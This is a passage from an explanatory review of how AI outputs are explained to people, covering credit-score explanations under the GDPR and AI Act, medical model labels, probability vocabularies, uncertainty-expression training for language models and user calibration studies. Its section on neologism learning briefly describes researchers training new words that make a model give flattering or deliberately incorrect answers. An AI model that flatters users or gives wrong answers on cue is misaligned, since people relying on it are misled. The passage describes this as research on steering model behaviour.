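- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had given CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data earn the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check the agency's account.

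The Court of Justice instead held that CK has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The agency cannot refuse to explain the calculation because it is complex. According to the Court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), CK must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how.

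An invented formula shows the difficulty:

score = 100 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = 0.9 − 1.3a + 0.4b − 0.7c

Here a is 1 for applicants under 25 and 0 for others, b is 1 for those with a fixed phone line and 0 for others, and c is the number of times they have moved house in the past two years. A 23-year-old applicant with a fixed line and two moves has z = −1.4 and a score of about 20. Most people shown all of this would still not know why the score was low. The sentence "if you had not moved house in the past two years, your score would have been 50" is much easier to use. The Court suggested information of this kind, about how far different data would have changed the result, and left the court in Vienna to decide whether that would be enough for CK.

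The sentence has the limits of any counterfactual. It leaves out that being under 25 lowered z by 1.3, nearly as much as the two moves did. A lender choosing a helpful counterfactual would probably avoid age, since nobody can change it. But according to the Court, the right exists mainly to let people contest the decision, and someone who suspects age discrimination needs to know about that factor. An explanation that helps a person get approved next time may therefore not help them challenge the refusal.

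A concise explanation is also harder to check than a formula. CK could have hired someone to recalculate her score from the expert's full list, but with a one-sentence explanation she has to trust the agency, whose earlier account did not match its decision. The Court's partial answer applies when a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The company must then show the disputed material to a regulator or judge, who decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

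### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, aimed at decisions in which a person may have made the final decision. *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, applies when an organisation has based a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

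In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian government, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) write that the list in Annex III includes systems that assess creditworthiness, sort job applications, grade students, set health and life insurance prices, and decide who gets public benefits. The entry on credit excludes fraud detection. The right does not extend to safety components in critical infrastructure, although Annex III also lists them.

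On one reading, Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers any use of AI that is likely to influence a decision substantially. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions were long thought not to apply when a person properly reviewed each case, even if that person tended to defer to the machine. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023 by holding that a credit agency's score could itself count as an automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. Article 86 therefore adds less than its drafters expected. It also doesn't apply where another EU law already provides the same right, so a case like CK's would stay under the GDPR.

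Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows both dates. But the postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* likewise notes that the delay does not extend to other duties for high-risk systems.

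Someone refused a loan in December 2026 may still be unable to use Article 86, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed part of Chapter III. Article 111 also exempts systems already in use before the new date unless their design changes significantly. Read literally, this would exclude every credit-scoring system now in service. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The applicant could argue that Article 86 still applies because it has its own date and refers directly to the list in Annex III. The amended law does not expressly resolve the conflict, so the safer course for now is to rely on the GDPR where it applies.

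### A fact label for a medical model

Unlike loan applicants, clinicians may use the same model hundreds of times and need to know when to distrust it. Sendak, Gao and colleagues proposed a one-page label in *Presenting Machine Learning Model Information to Clinical End Users with Model Facts Labels* (2020). Their example was Sepsis Watch, a model used at Duke University Hospital that estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) within the next four hours.

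The label begins with the model's name, version and a short summary. It then lists the output, the target population, the source of the training data and the validation results, followed by directions for use and warnings. One warning is against using the model in intensive care without further evaluation, because its developers had not trained or tested it there. Another is that the model gives no rationale for a high score, so clinicians must combine the score with other information about the patient.

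Such warnings are useful because they state the limits of the output, as the more successful chatbots in the experiment by Xuan and colleagues did. But a nurse may not think of the label when an alarm goes off. Its performance figures also take work to interpret. Suppose a label gives a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 20%. The nurse needs to understand that the alarm misses four in ten cases of sepsis, and that four in five alarms are false. A reader could easily mistake the 60% for the chance that a patient with an alarm has sepsis.

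The label is for clinicians, and patients would need something else. A patient has little use for knowing when the hospital collected the training data, but might want to know whether the doctor would have ordered the same test without the alarm.

### The UK's public algorithm records

The UK government publishes records of its algorithms using a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which became mandatory for central government departments in 2024. The standard applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or interact directly with the public, with exemptions for matters such as national security.

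Each record has two tiers. Tier 1 is a short, plain-language description of what the tool does and why the organisation uses it, with a contact address. Tier 2, for readers who want detail, covers who owns and supplied the tool, how it fits into the decision, what staff do when they use it, how people can appeal, what data and models it relies on, and what risks the organisation has identified.

In a hypothetical example, a department publishes a record for a tool that selects benefit claims for extra checks. A claimant could learn from it that the tool exists, that an official makes the final decision and where to appeal, but not whether the tool had selected their own claim, or why. A journalist or campaign group could use the same record to compare departments, ask for the risk assessments, or notice that a department had described a tool's purpose but not its error rate.

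People affected by a decision can therefore benefit from a record they never read, if somebody else reads it for them. This reasonably justifies the length of Tier 2, but it means the record serves public scrutiny more than it explains decisions to individuals. The benefit also depends on departments publishing records promptly and describing their tools accurately.

### The international standards

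Two documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC deal directly with these subjects. ISO/IEC TS 6254, from 2025, describes ways to make machine learning models and AI systems explainable. According to its official summary, it considers the aims of developers, policymakers and end users, among others. The document gives guidance on which methods suit which aims at each stage of a system's life. As a technical specification, it is more a guide to the options than a form for organisations to fill in.

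ISO/IEC 12792, also from 2025, is a transparency taxonomy that defines the pieces of information an organisation might disclose about an AI system and relates them to the needs of different groups. If a hospital and its supplier both use these definitions, they are more likely to mean the same thing by an entry on training data or intended use.

The documents could make labels and records more consistent, but they are written for the people who prepare explanations. Their official summaries include no test of whether a patient or borrower understands the result. An organisation could choose a suitable method from one document, fill in every relevant item from the other, and still produce a page that most of its customers misread.

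### Testing a form on its readers

Researchers outside AI have tested whether standard formats help ordinary readers, with encouraging results. *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch, 2009) reports a randomised trial with 231 American adults. Participants saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one much more effective than the other. Some advertisements came with the usual small print, and others with a drug facts box, a table showing how people had fared with and without each drug.

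| Result | Drug facts box | Usual small print |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that one drug was a lot more effective | 70% | 8% |
| Would choose the better drug | 68% | 31% |

Kelley, Cesca and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about privacy policies in *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010). In their online study of 764 people, readers found information more accurately and quickly in standard formats than in ordinary policies.

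Both studies compared a standard format with long, unhelpful text, so they show that a well-designed form can be much better than small print. They are weaker evidence about AI notices. The benefit of a heartburn drug fits in a table, and participants could use the table to answer the questions they faced. A credit notice prompts questions that readers can't answer from it, such as whether having fewer loans would help. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people who had only a feature importance chart and a short note missed this kind of gap in most of their answers.

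A fair test of a credit notice would therefore include questions that the notice doesn't answer, and might also include one about what readers would do next. A borrower who correctly repeats "number of loans" from the notice, but plans to take out another loan to improve the score, may still end up worse off.

### Uniform forms and what patients need

Uniform forms have practical advantages over notices that each company writes in its own way, even when some readers don't understand them. A borrower refused by three lenders can see whether all three gave the same reason. A regulator can search thousands of notices for a reason that appears suspiciously often, or compare a sample of notices with the lender's model. People also get used to a layout, so the tenth notice takes less effort to read than the first.

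One objection to standard forms is that an organisation can fill them in without explaining anything. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, argues that explanations should be judged by whether patients can use them, not only by whether patients received them. In Ankolekar's example, a radiologist's software marks a nodule on a lung scan as 87% likely to be malignant and produces a heat map of the parts of the image it focused on. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, neither the figure nor the map answers the question.

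More technical detail would probably not help. Ankolekar cites research in which too much detail led patients to defer to their doctor. Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty with health information in general, and many highly educated people struggle with medical statistics. The doctor may not understand the output either, or may already have deferred to it. In a study of radiologists reading mammograms, incorrect AI suggestions made even experienced radiologists more likely to reach the wrong diagnosis.

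Ankolekar proposes that an explanation for patients could cover four things: what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its main limitations, and the alternatives. For the nodule, staff might explain that the software recommends a biopsy as the next step, that it has wrongly flagged some harmless nodules, that its makers tested it on few people under 40, and that a repeat scan in three months is another option. Staff could then measure how well the explanation worked by asking the patient about these points.

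This is still a standard form, since every patient would get the same four headings. The disagreement is more about what the form should contain and how to judge it than about uniformity. Ankolekar's headings also leave out why the software flagged this nodule, which was the patient's question. That may be sensible if nobody knows why, but the explanation should then say so.

Ankolekar overstates how far the AI Act entitles patients to explanations of medical recommendations. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only the systems listed in Annex III, such as those for emergency triage. Software that reads lung scans usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, which puts it under Annex I. The GDPR may not help either, because a doctor normally makes the final decision. As Ankolekar points out, the human oversight meant to protect patients can weaken their claim to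 an explanation.

Consumer groups also worry that organisations will comply in form only, but their proposals would make explanations longer. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, warns that without official guidelines Article 86 could become a "purely formal obligation". BEUC wants explanations that help people recognise breaches of the law, including biased data, poor validation and missing human oversight. It also wants organisations to provide explanations without being asked, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse to provide one.

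A single page can hardly do all of this and stay short enough for a worried patient. A possible compromise, based on the UK's two tiers, is a brief explanation for the person affected and a fuller record for a lawyer, regulator or consumer group. The brief explanation is the one to test on patients and borrowers. It matters more that an outside expert could use the fuller record to find a fault, which is the kind of checking the expert in CK's case had in mind.

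## Shared vocabulary: agreed scales, glossaries and new terms

A standard form can include a line for the system's confidence, but if the entry is "likely", readers still have to decide what probability that means. An organisation can try to settle this in advance by agreeing on a closed list of words, so that writers don't improvise, and a fixed meaning for each word. Readers then have to know those meanings and use them instead of their own. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have been trying to make such vocabularies work since long before chatbots existed.

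### Sherman Kent's odds

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

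Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), describes how he and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to prevent this from happening again. They first picked 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. On the second attempt they started from the odds and kept only five levels:

| Kent's phrase | Central figure | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
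| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2–12% |

"Likely" was an accepted synonym for "probable". Kent gave "possible" no number and reserved it for events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. Writers were not to modify it, which ruled out "serious possibility".

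Kent's scale has no term for a 15% chance. Its chart puts "probably not" at 30%, but Kent explains "unlikely", a synonym, as about 25%. Synonyms also kept appearing, and Kent calculated that if "we believe" and "likely" each meant 75%, "we believe it likely" would mean only 56%. Aerial photograph interpreters had their own definitions, and their "possible" meant roughly the same as Kent's "probable".

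Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the chart, and others objected that it gave language a false precision. Kent called these objectors "poets" and gave up trying to get the chart printed in every estimate. But he conceded their point that many readers are poets too, and take in the general feel of a sentence however carefully the writer chose the odds.

### Two official scales

American intelligence agencies now have an official scale, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually called ICD 203. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a different scale, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) describe in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

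| ICD 203 term | Chance | IPCC term | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

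A 60% chance is "likely" in an intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in an IPCC climate report. An 85% chance is "very likely" on the intelligence scale but only "likely" on the IPCC scale. Someone who had learned one scale would therefore misread documents that use the other.

The IPCC's ranges also overlap. "Likely" extends to 100%, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". This lets scientists state a minimum probability without claiming to know more. In ordinary conversation, though, people assume that a speaker who says "likely" has decided against "very likely", so a reader could reasonably think the range stops at 90%.

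### What readers do with a scale

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers follow the IPCC's definitions. They gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the report's authors had in mind. Some volunteers got no help, some saw the IPCC's key and could return to it by clicking a button, and the rest saw a range of numbers next to the probability word in every sentence.

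When the sentences contained no numbers, 53% of people's best estimates fell outside the IPCC's range, compared with 41% when numbers were included. Without numbers, the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". With a range below 10% printed beside it, the median for "very unlikely" was still 17%.

Awkward sentences may explain part of this. The researchers had reworded four sentences to balance the number of positive and negative terms, and three of them then contained double negatives. One said it was very unlikely that heat waves would not become more frequent. A reader who lost track of the second negative would have given a high figure when the right one was low.

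The pattern held, however, in a much larger study of people in 24 countries and 17 languages, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014). In a later summary, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) writes that readers in every sample placed the statements closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) in *Verbal probabilities*, average agreement with the IPCC's ranges was 27% when readers had a link to the key and 40% when the numbers were in the text.

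Sixty percent of answers missed the range even though it was printed in the same sentence. Budescu suggested to SciDev.Net reporters Verma, Howgego and Padma that people's own views about the climate had influenced their estimates, although the researchers had stressed that they weren't asking for opinions. The overlapping ranges probably contributed to the errors too.

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the ICD 203 scale, which has no such overlaps. Their 924 participants, mostly Australian, read eight statements from intelligence reports, such as one saying that the situation in Afghanistan would very likely get worse. For each, they gave the lowest, highest and best estimate of what the authors meant. The researchers compared each person's range with the official one:

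overlap = width that both ranges cover ÷ distance from the lowest to the highest point of either

For example, the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%. If someone answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 percentage points (5 to 15) of the 19 they cover together (1 to 20), an overlap of 53%.

| How readers could see the official range | Average overlap | Best estimate inside the official range |
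|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| By clicking a link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| By hovering over the word | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Numbers in brackets worked far better than anything else, partly because the test made success easier. Participants had to say what a word was intended to mean when the sentence already contained the answer, so they could copy it. The experiments show that readers given numbers come closer to the intended meaning, but neither team asked participants to make a decision using the statements, so we don't know whether numbers also lead to better decisions.

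### Why a key printed elsewhere does little

Most people never looked at the key. In the group with a link, 47% clicked it at least once, usually for only two of the eight statements. A similar share said they had used the hover function, even though Wintle and colleagues had added instructions pointing it out after only four of the 12 people who had it in a pilot noticed it. Among people who used the help, the overlap was higher, at 44% for the link and 49% for hovering, but still well below the overlap for brackets.

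People see no reason to look up a familiar word like "likely", so writer and reader each assume that the other uses it as they do. Budescu and colleagues call this an "illusion of communication" in their 2009 paper.

A reader who does check also has to override a lifelong habit. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who are trained to link particular phrases to particular numbers. The numbers forecasters gave for a phrase still varied with the context as much as other people's did. If the range is printed, the reader doesn't have to remember it.

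Another option is to change the definitions to match what readers already think the terms mean. Budescu and colleagues derived a set of ranges from how Americans said they used four of the IPCC's terms. About 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations of the IPCC's sentences fell within these ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. Budescu recommends that the IPCC adopt such ranges, remove the overlaps and print the numbers every time.

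Ordinary usage is vaguest for very high and very low chances. When Wintle and colleagues averaged many people's answers, the averages for terms meaning near-certainty were closer to the middle of the scale. They argue that some words may have to be reserved for the extremes, whatever the public currently takes them to mean. For example, a doctor needs a way to say that a risk is below 1%, and a scale based only on average usage might not have a term for it.

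### Whether writers follow the scale

A closed list also fails if writers ignore it. The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion article by a former analyst, says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments the analyst had written or edited used the ICD 203 framework. Analysts constantly wrote "likely" and "unlikely", but without the official ranges in mind. The article proposes replacing the seven bands with four. Its account of usage is one person's recollection, but *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of the IPCC's special reports, notes similar criticism that authors applied the panel's vocabulary inconsistently.

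If this is common, printing the official range after every "likely" could do harm, because it would put exact numbers on a loosely chosen word. The number has to come from the writer's own estimate. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that worked this way from 2004 to 2011, with phrases such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first, worried that readers would think someone had calculated the figures, but they got used to it. The head of the trial reported that the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgements behind them.

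### Teaching a language model to use the words

Software could make a chatbot stick to a closed list and print a range after every word. It would still have to pick the right word, and the GPT-4o answers in which "very likely" signalled less accuracy than "I think" show that models can do this badly. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, present a training method that bases the word on how consistently the model gives the same answer:

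1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with the normal randomness in its wording left on.
2. For each answer, measure what share of the other nine do not contradict it.
3. Look up the phrase for that share in a fixed table.
4. Add the phrase to the answer. In one version a second model works it into the sentence, and in another a short sentence such as "It is likely" goes at the end.
5. Train the model on the rewritten answers, so that it learns to choose the phrase without needing ten attempts.

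The table follows a review of how people interpret such phrases. "Likely" covers agreement from 55% to 70%, "quite likely" goes up to 80%, "very likely" up to 90%, and "certain" covers the rest. This gives "likely" a third official meaning, narrower than either of the others. For the broken refrigerator, ten attempts might look like this:

| Answer | Times given | Agreement among the other nine | Phrase |
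|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty relay | 7 | 6 of 9 (67%) | Likely |
| Failed compressor | 2 | 1 of 9 (11%) | Almost impossible |
| Broken thermostat | 1 | 0 of 9 (0%) | Impossible |

Eikema and colleagues call an answer's wording faithful if it matches this agreement, whether or not the answer is right. For an answer that makes one claim, the score is:

faithfulness = 1 − |D − C|

Here D is the probability the wording conveys and C is the agreement. A flat statement that the relay is faulty conveys 100%, so it scores 1 − |1 − 0.67| = 0.67. "Likely", taken as 65%, scores 0.98. The researchers average the scores within each of three groups, answers with low, medium and high agreement, and then average the three results. A model that always sounds certain therefore ends up near 0.5.

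The untrained models did no better than that. OLMo2 13B, a fairly small open model, scored 0.52 on a set of trivia questions, and only 0.58 when asked to express its uncertainty. After training with the phrases worked into its sentences, it scored 0.78. It did almost as well on two other question sets it had not trained on, and its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. A version that estimated the agreement as a number scored 0.81, so a chatbot could plausibly give both a word and a figure, the format that helped human readers most.

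### Agreement is not truth

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time will describe it as "certain". In the case described earlier, misleading input names led Gemma-3-27B to the same wrong answer about a small program in 26 of 30 attempts. Under the table, that answer would have rated as "very likely", because 25 of the other 29 attempts agreed with it. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge this limit and treat correctness as a separate problem for developers to solve when they build the original model. Developers can instead train a model to match its wording to how often its answers are right, but that requires questions with known answers, while Eikema and colleagues' method needs only the questions.

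Most users care about how likely an answer is to be right. Agreement between answers helps them only to the extent that it correlates with accuracy. The two correlated reasonably well in the small Qwen models described earlier, where agreement was a better sign of correctness than the models' stated confidence.

The words at the bottom of the table can also make a lack of knowledge look like evidence against an answer. After training, OLMo2 labelled 34% of its trivia answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it sometimes replied that it was almost impossible that Roger Michell had. A reader would think there was evidence against Michell and wonder why the model had named him. The model kept giving different names, probably because it lacked the information. Kent assigned no odds to "possible" so that it could be used in this sort of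 case, and Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they simply lack knowledge. "I don't know, but my best guess is Roger Michell" would be clearer than any phrase in the table.

The score doesn't penalise this, because "impossible" perfectly matches zero agreement. The researchers also didn't test the phrases on readers. GPT-5 judged how confident each answer sounded, and its ratings closely matched the researchers' own, which were based on published figures for what the phrases mean. The method could give a chatbot a consistent vocabulary, but people would still need to see the numbers or learn what the words mean.

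### Ordinary words with technical meanings

Probability words at least refer to the same kind of thing on every scale. "Confidence" doesn't.

| Where it appears | What "confidence" describes |
|---|---|
| Everyday speech | How sure a person feels |
| IPCC reports | The strength of the evidence and how far it agrees |
| US intelligence reports | How good the grounds for a judgement are |
| Machine learning | Usually the probability a model attaches to its output |
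| Eikema and colleagues' method | How often a model's answers agree |

Mastrandrea and colleagues distinguish confidence, in the IPCC's sense, from probability. Someone with decades of weather records can have excellent grounds for saying that the chance of rain is 50%, and an intelligence analyst can have high confidence that the chance of a coup is only 10%. If the analyst writes "we have high confidence that a coup is unlikely", a hurried reader may remember "high" and "coup". ODNI therefore forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

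That rule followed some bad experiences. The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among those that used confidence language without explaining it. The estimate was badly wrong, and Congress later required reviewers to check whether reports express uncertainty properly. Users of an AI product face the same problem when it labels an answer "high confidence" without saying what the label measures.

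"Bias" is at least as troublesome. Most people take it to mean unfair prejudice, statisticians use it for a consistent tendency to estimate too high or too low, and engineers sometimes use it for a constant in a formula, like the 0.9 at the start of the invented credit calculation in the section on notices. A hospital administrator might be alarmed if a supplier truthfully said that its model had 40,000 biases.

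The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, defines more than a hundred AI terms so that developers, buyers and regulators can use them in the same way. It defines bias broadly, as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups compared with others. This covers unfair treatment but also appropriate differences, such as a sepsis model giving higher scores to patients with a fever. A patient who reads that a hospital has "assessed bias in line with the standard" would need to know which differences the hospital looked for and which it decided were acceptable.

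Such a standard is most useful to people who write contracts and technical documents, since they have a reason to look terms up. For everyone else, a glossary has the same weakness as the key behind a link. Readers are more likely to open it for "hyperparameter" than for "bias" or "confidence", even though those two words are more likely to mislead them. It is often better to avoid such words. For example, a notice could say "this model misses more cases of sepsis in women than in men" instead of using the word "bias".

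### New words for machine concepts

All of these remedies assume that existing words, if defined carefully enough, can describe what an AI system does. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that they can't, because people and machines have different concepts and a human word applied to a model brings in assumptions that may not hold. They propose coining words for human concepts that people want to teach machines and for machine concepts that people need to learn. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they taught a model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made them more varied.

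*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to teach a language model new words. A model stores each word in its vocabulary as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers added an embedding for a new word and adjusted only those numbers, using examples of the concept the word should stand for. For instance, they might train an invented word such as "zorp" on flattering answers, then ask the model for a zorp answer. Because the rest of the model stays the same, the new word has to work with concepts the model already has. The researchers used such words to control flattery, incorrect answers and text length, among other things.

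Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what its new words meant. It described a word they had trained on incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". They tested such descriptions by putting them into the model's instructions and checking whether they produced the same behaviour as the new words. Some descriptions passed even though they contained words that people would think had nothing to do with the concept. The researchers call these words "machine-only synonyms".

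This is good evidence that people and models can connect words differently, but it also makes the descriptions risky as definitions for people, because the test shows only that a description works on a model. Someone who read the description of incorrect answers might expect rambling or unfinished text and be unprepared for a fluent sentence with the wrong date.

Non-specialist users would also have to learn every new word, which is a serious objection when most people won't click a link to find out what "likely" means. One advantage of an unfamiliar word is that nobody thinks they already know it. People also pick up new words readily when they need them. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of "doomscrolling", but that word names something its users already do and its parts hint at its meaning, neither of which would be true of a word for a pattern inside a language model.

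If a short description in plain English accurately conveys what one of these new words means, a chatbot could use the description instead. Otherwise, people would have to learn the word from many examples, as the model did. Researchers who study a model every day might find that worthwhile, but someone with a broken refrigerator would be better off with a sentence that says what the chatbot checked and how often it is right about relays.

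## Calibration sessions and other training for users

People can learn when to rely on an AI system from an explanation or by watching it succeed and fail. Calibration sessions use the second method. People interpret sample outputs, find out the correct reading or the true result, and adjust. The term "calibration session" covers three exercises with different aims.

| Step | Judging one's own certainty | Learning a system's weak spots | Agreeing with colleagues |
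|---|---|---|---|
| Sample cases | Questions with known answers | Cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong | Outputs that people may read differently |
| Private judgement | An answer, and how sure the person is | Whether to rely on the AI | What the output means and what to do about it |
| Disclosure | The right answer, and how often the person is right at each level of confidence | The right answer and the AI's answer | Everyone's readings, and the true result if anyone knows it |
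| Discussion | Why the confidence was too high or too low | What the case has in common with others | Which rule to follow from now on |
| Retest | New questions | New cases | New outputs, which people read separately |

Telling people whether an answer is right strongly affects how they judge that answer. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, confidence labels stopped affecting trust once people knew whether the answer was right. Training is useful only if people also judge answers better when nobody tells them which ones are right.

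### Learning how sure to be

A person who is right 60% of the time but feels 90% sure will often overrule a system that is right 75% of the time. Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested whether correcting people's confidence in themselves would improve their use of AI advice. Participants used eight facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

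The training had 20 practice cases. In each one, participants made a prediction and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. They then saw the true answer and whether their confidence had been appropriate, too high or too low. At the end, a chart compared their confidence with their accuracy. Someone who had felt 90% sure in ten cases but was right in only seven could learn to treat that feeling as a 70% chance.

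In an experiment where 241 people made predictions without AI advice, this feedback improved calibration. Asking people why their prediction might be wrong, before they gave their confidence, also improved it, although they found this more demanding. Betting coins on each prediction did not reliably help. People with no training were the worst calibrated, but they rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the two improved groups did.

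Another 117 people then made predictions with an AI system, about half of them after the feedback training. The AI was right in 15 of 20 cases, and its confidence figures were well calibrated. Training reduced underreliance but did not significantly change overreliance.

Trained people more often sided with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This worked well when the AI was confident and right, or hesitant and wrong. They made more errors than untrained people when the AI was confident but wrong, or hesitant but right. Such cases occur even with a well-calibrated system, and they would be more common with a chatbot that states high confidence in nearly everything.

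The trained group's final answers were also more accurate, but some of this improvement probably came from practice at the task. The group had seen 20 extra cases with the true answers and was already more accurate than the other group before seeing any AI advice.

### Learning where a system goes wrong

Training people before they start using a system is called onboarding. For *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the system's general strengths and limitations and what its designers had optimised it for, as well as the reasons for particular predictions. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes a later project that produced training materials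 for a medical AI assistant. These materials affected how pathologists used the assistant.

Examples can teach some of this. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), online workers answered questions about short passages or pressed a button to let a simulated AI answer. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. An algorithm picked nine teaching examples that covered as much of this pattern as possible. After answering each one, workers saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two related examples, then wrote a lesson, ideally something like "the AI is good at soccer".

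Only 25 of the 50 workers in this group wrote accurate lessons. The group scored 58.2 out of 100 on later questions, compared with 57.6 for 50 workers who had no teaching. The taught workers were at a disadvantage because, unlike the untaught workers, they could not see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Workers who wrote accurate lessons scored 62.8, and those who wrote inaccurate ones scored 53.5. Learning the right lesson may have helped, or more careful workers may have done better at both writing lessons and answering questions.

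In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), the researchers gave people the rules instead of leaving them to work the rules out:

1. They recorded people's own answers and noted when people relied on the AI.
2. Software looked for groups of similar cases in which people would do better to rely on the AI more, or less.
3. A language model described each group in words, and revised the description when it also fitted cases outside the group.
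4. During training, people answered a sample case, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then saw the rule with more examples.
5. They repeated any cases they had got wrong.

One task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. The AI was right in 90% of images with more than five lights, but in only 62% of those with one to four. The other was to answer multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5.

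| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no training | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, rules shown during the task instead | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Training improved accuracy on traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points but did not help with exam questions. Another group, which trained on traffic lights with examples from a different method, scored 80.4%, not significantly better than untrained people. Mozannar and colleagues therefore argue that their training did more than make people familiar with the task. But the two trained groups were only 2.2 points apart, which could easily be chance, so practice may explain much of the gain.

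*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes another explanation for the exam result. Someone may know that an AI is weak in a subject and still use its answer because they have nothing better. The researchers therefore asked 20 people only whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them the rules from the 2023 study, and asked again. Eighteen got better at predicting when the AI would fail.

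This is a sensible measure, but the evidence for it is weak. The participants, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, saw the same questions twice, and there was no untrained group for comparison. They also applied rules to questions that the rules did not fit. On questions about machine learning, the share of correct predictions fell from 50% to 8%, although there were very few of these questions.

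### Agreeing on what an output means

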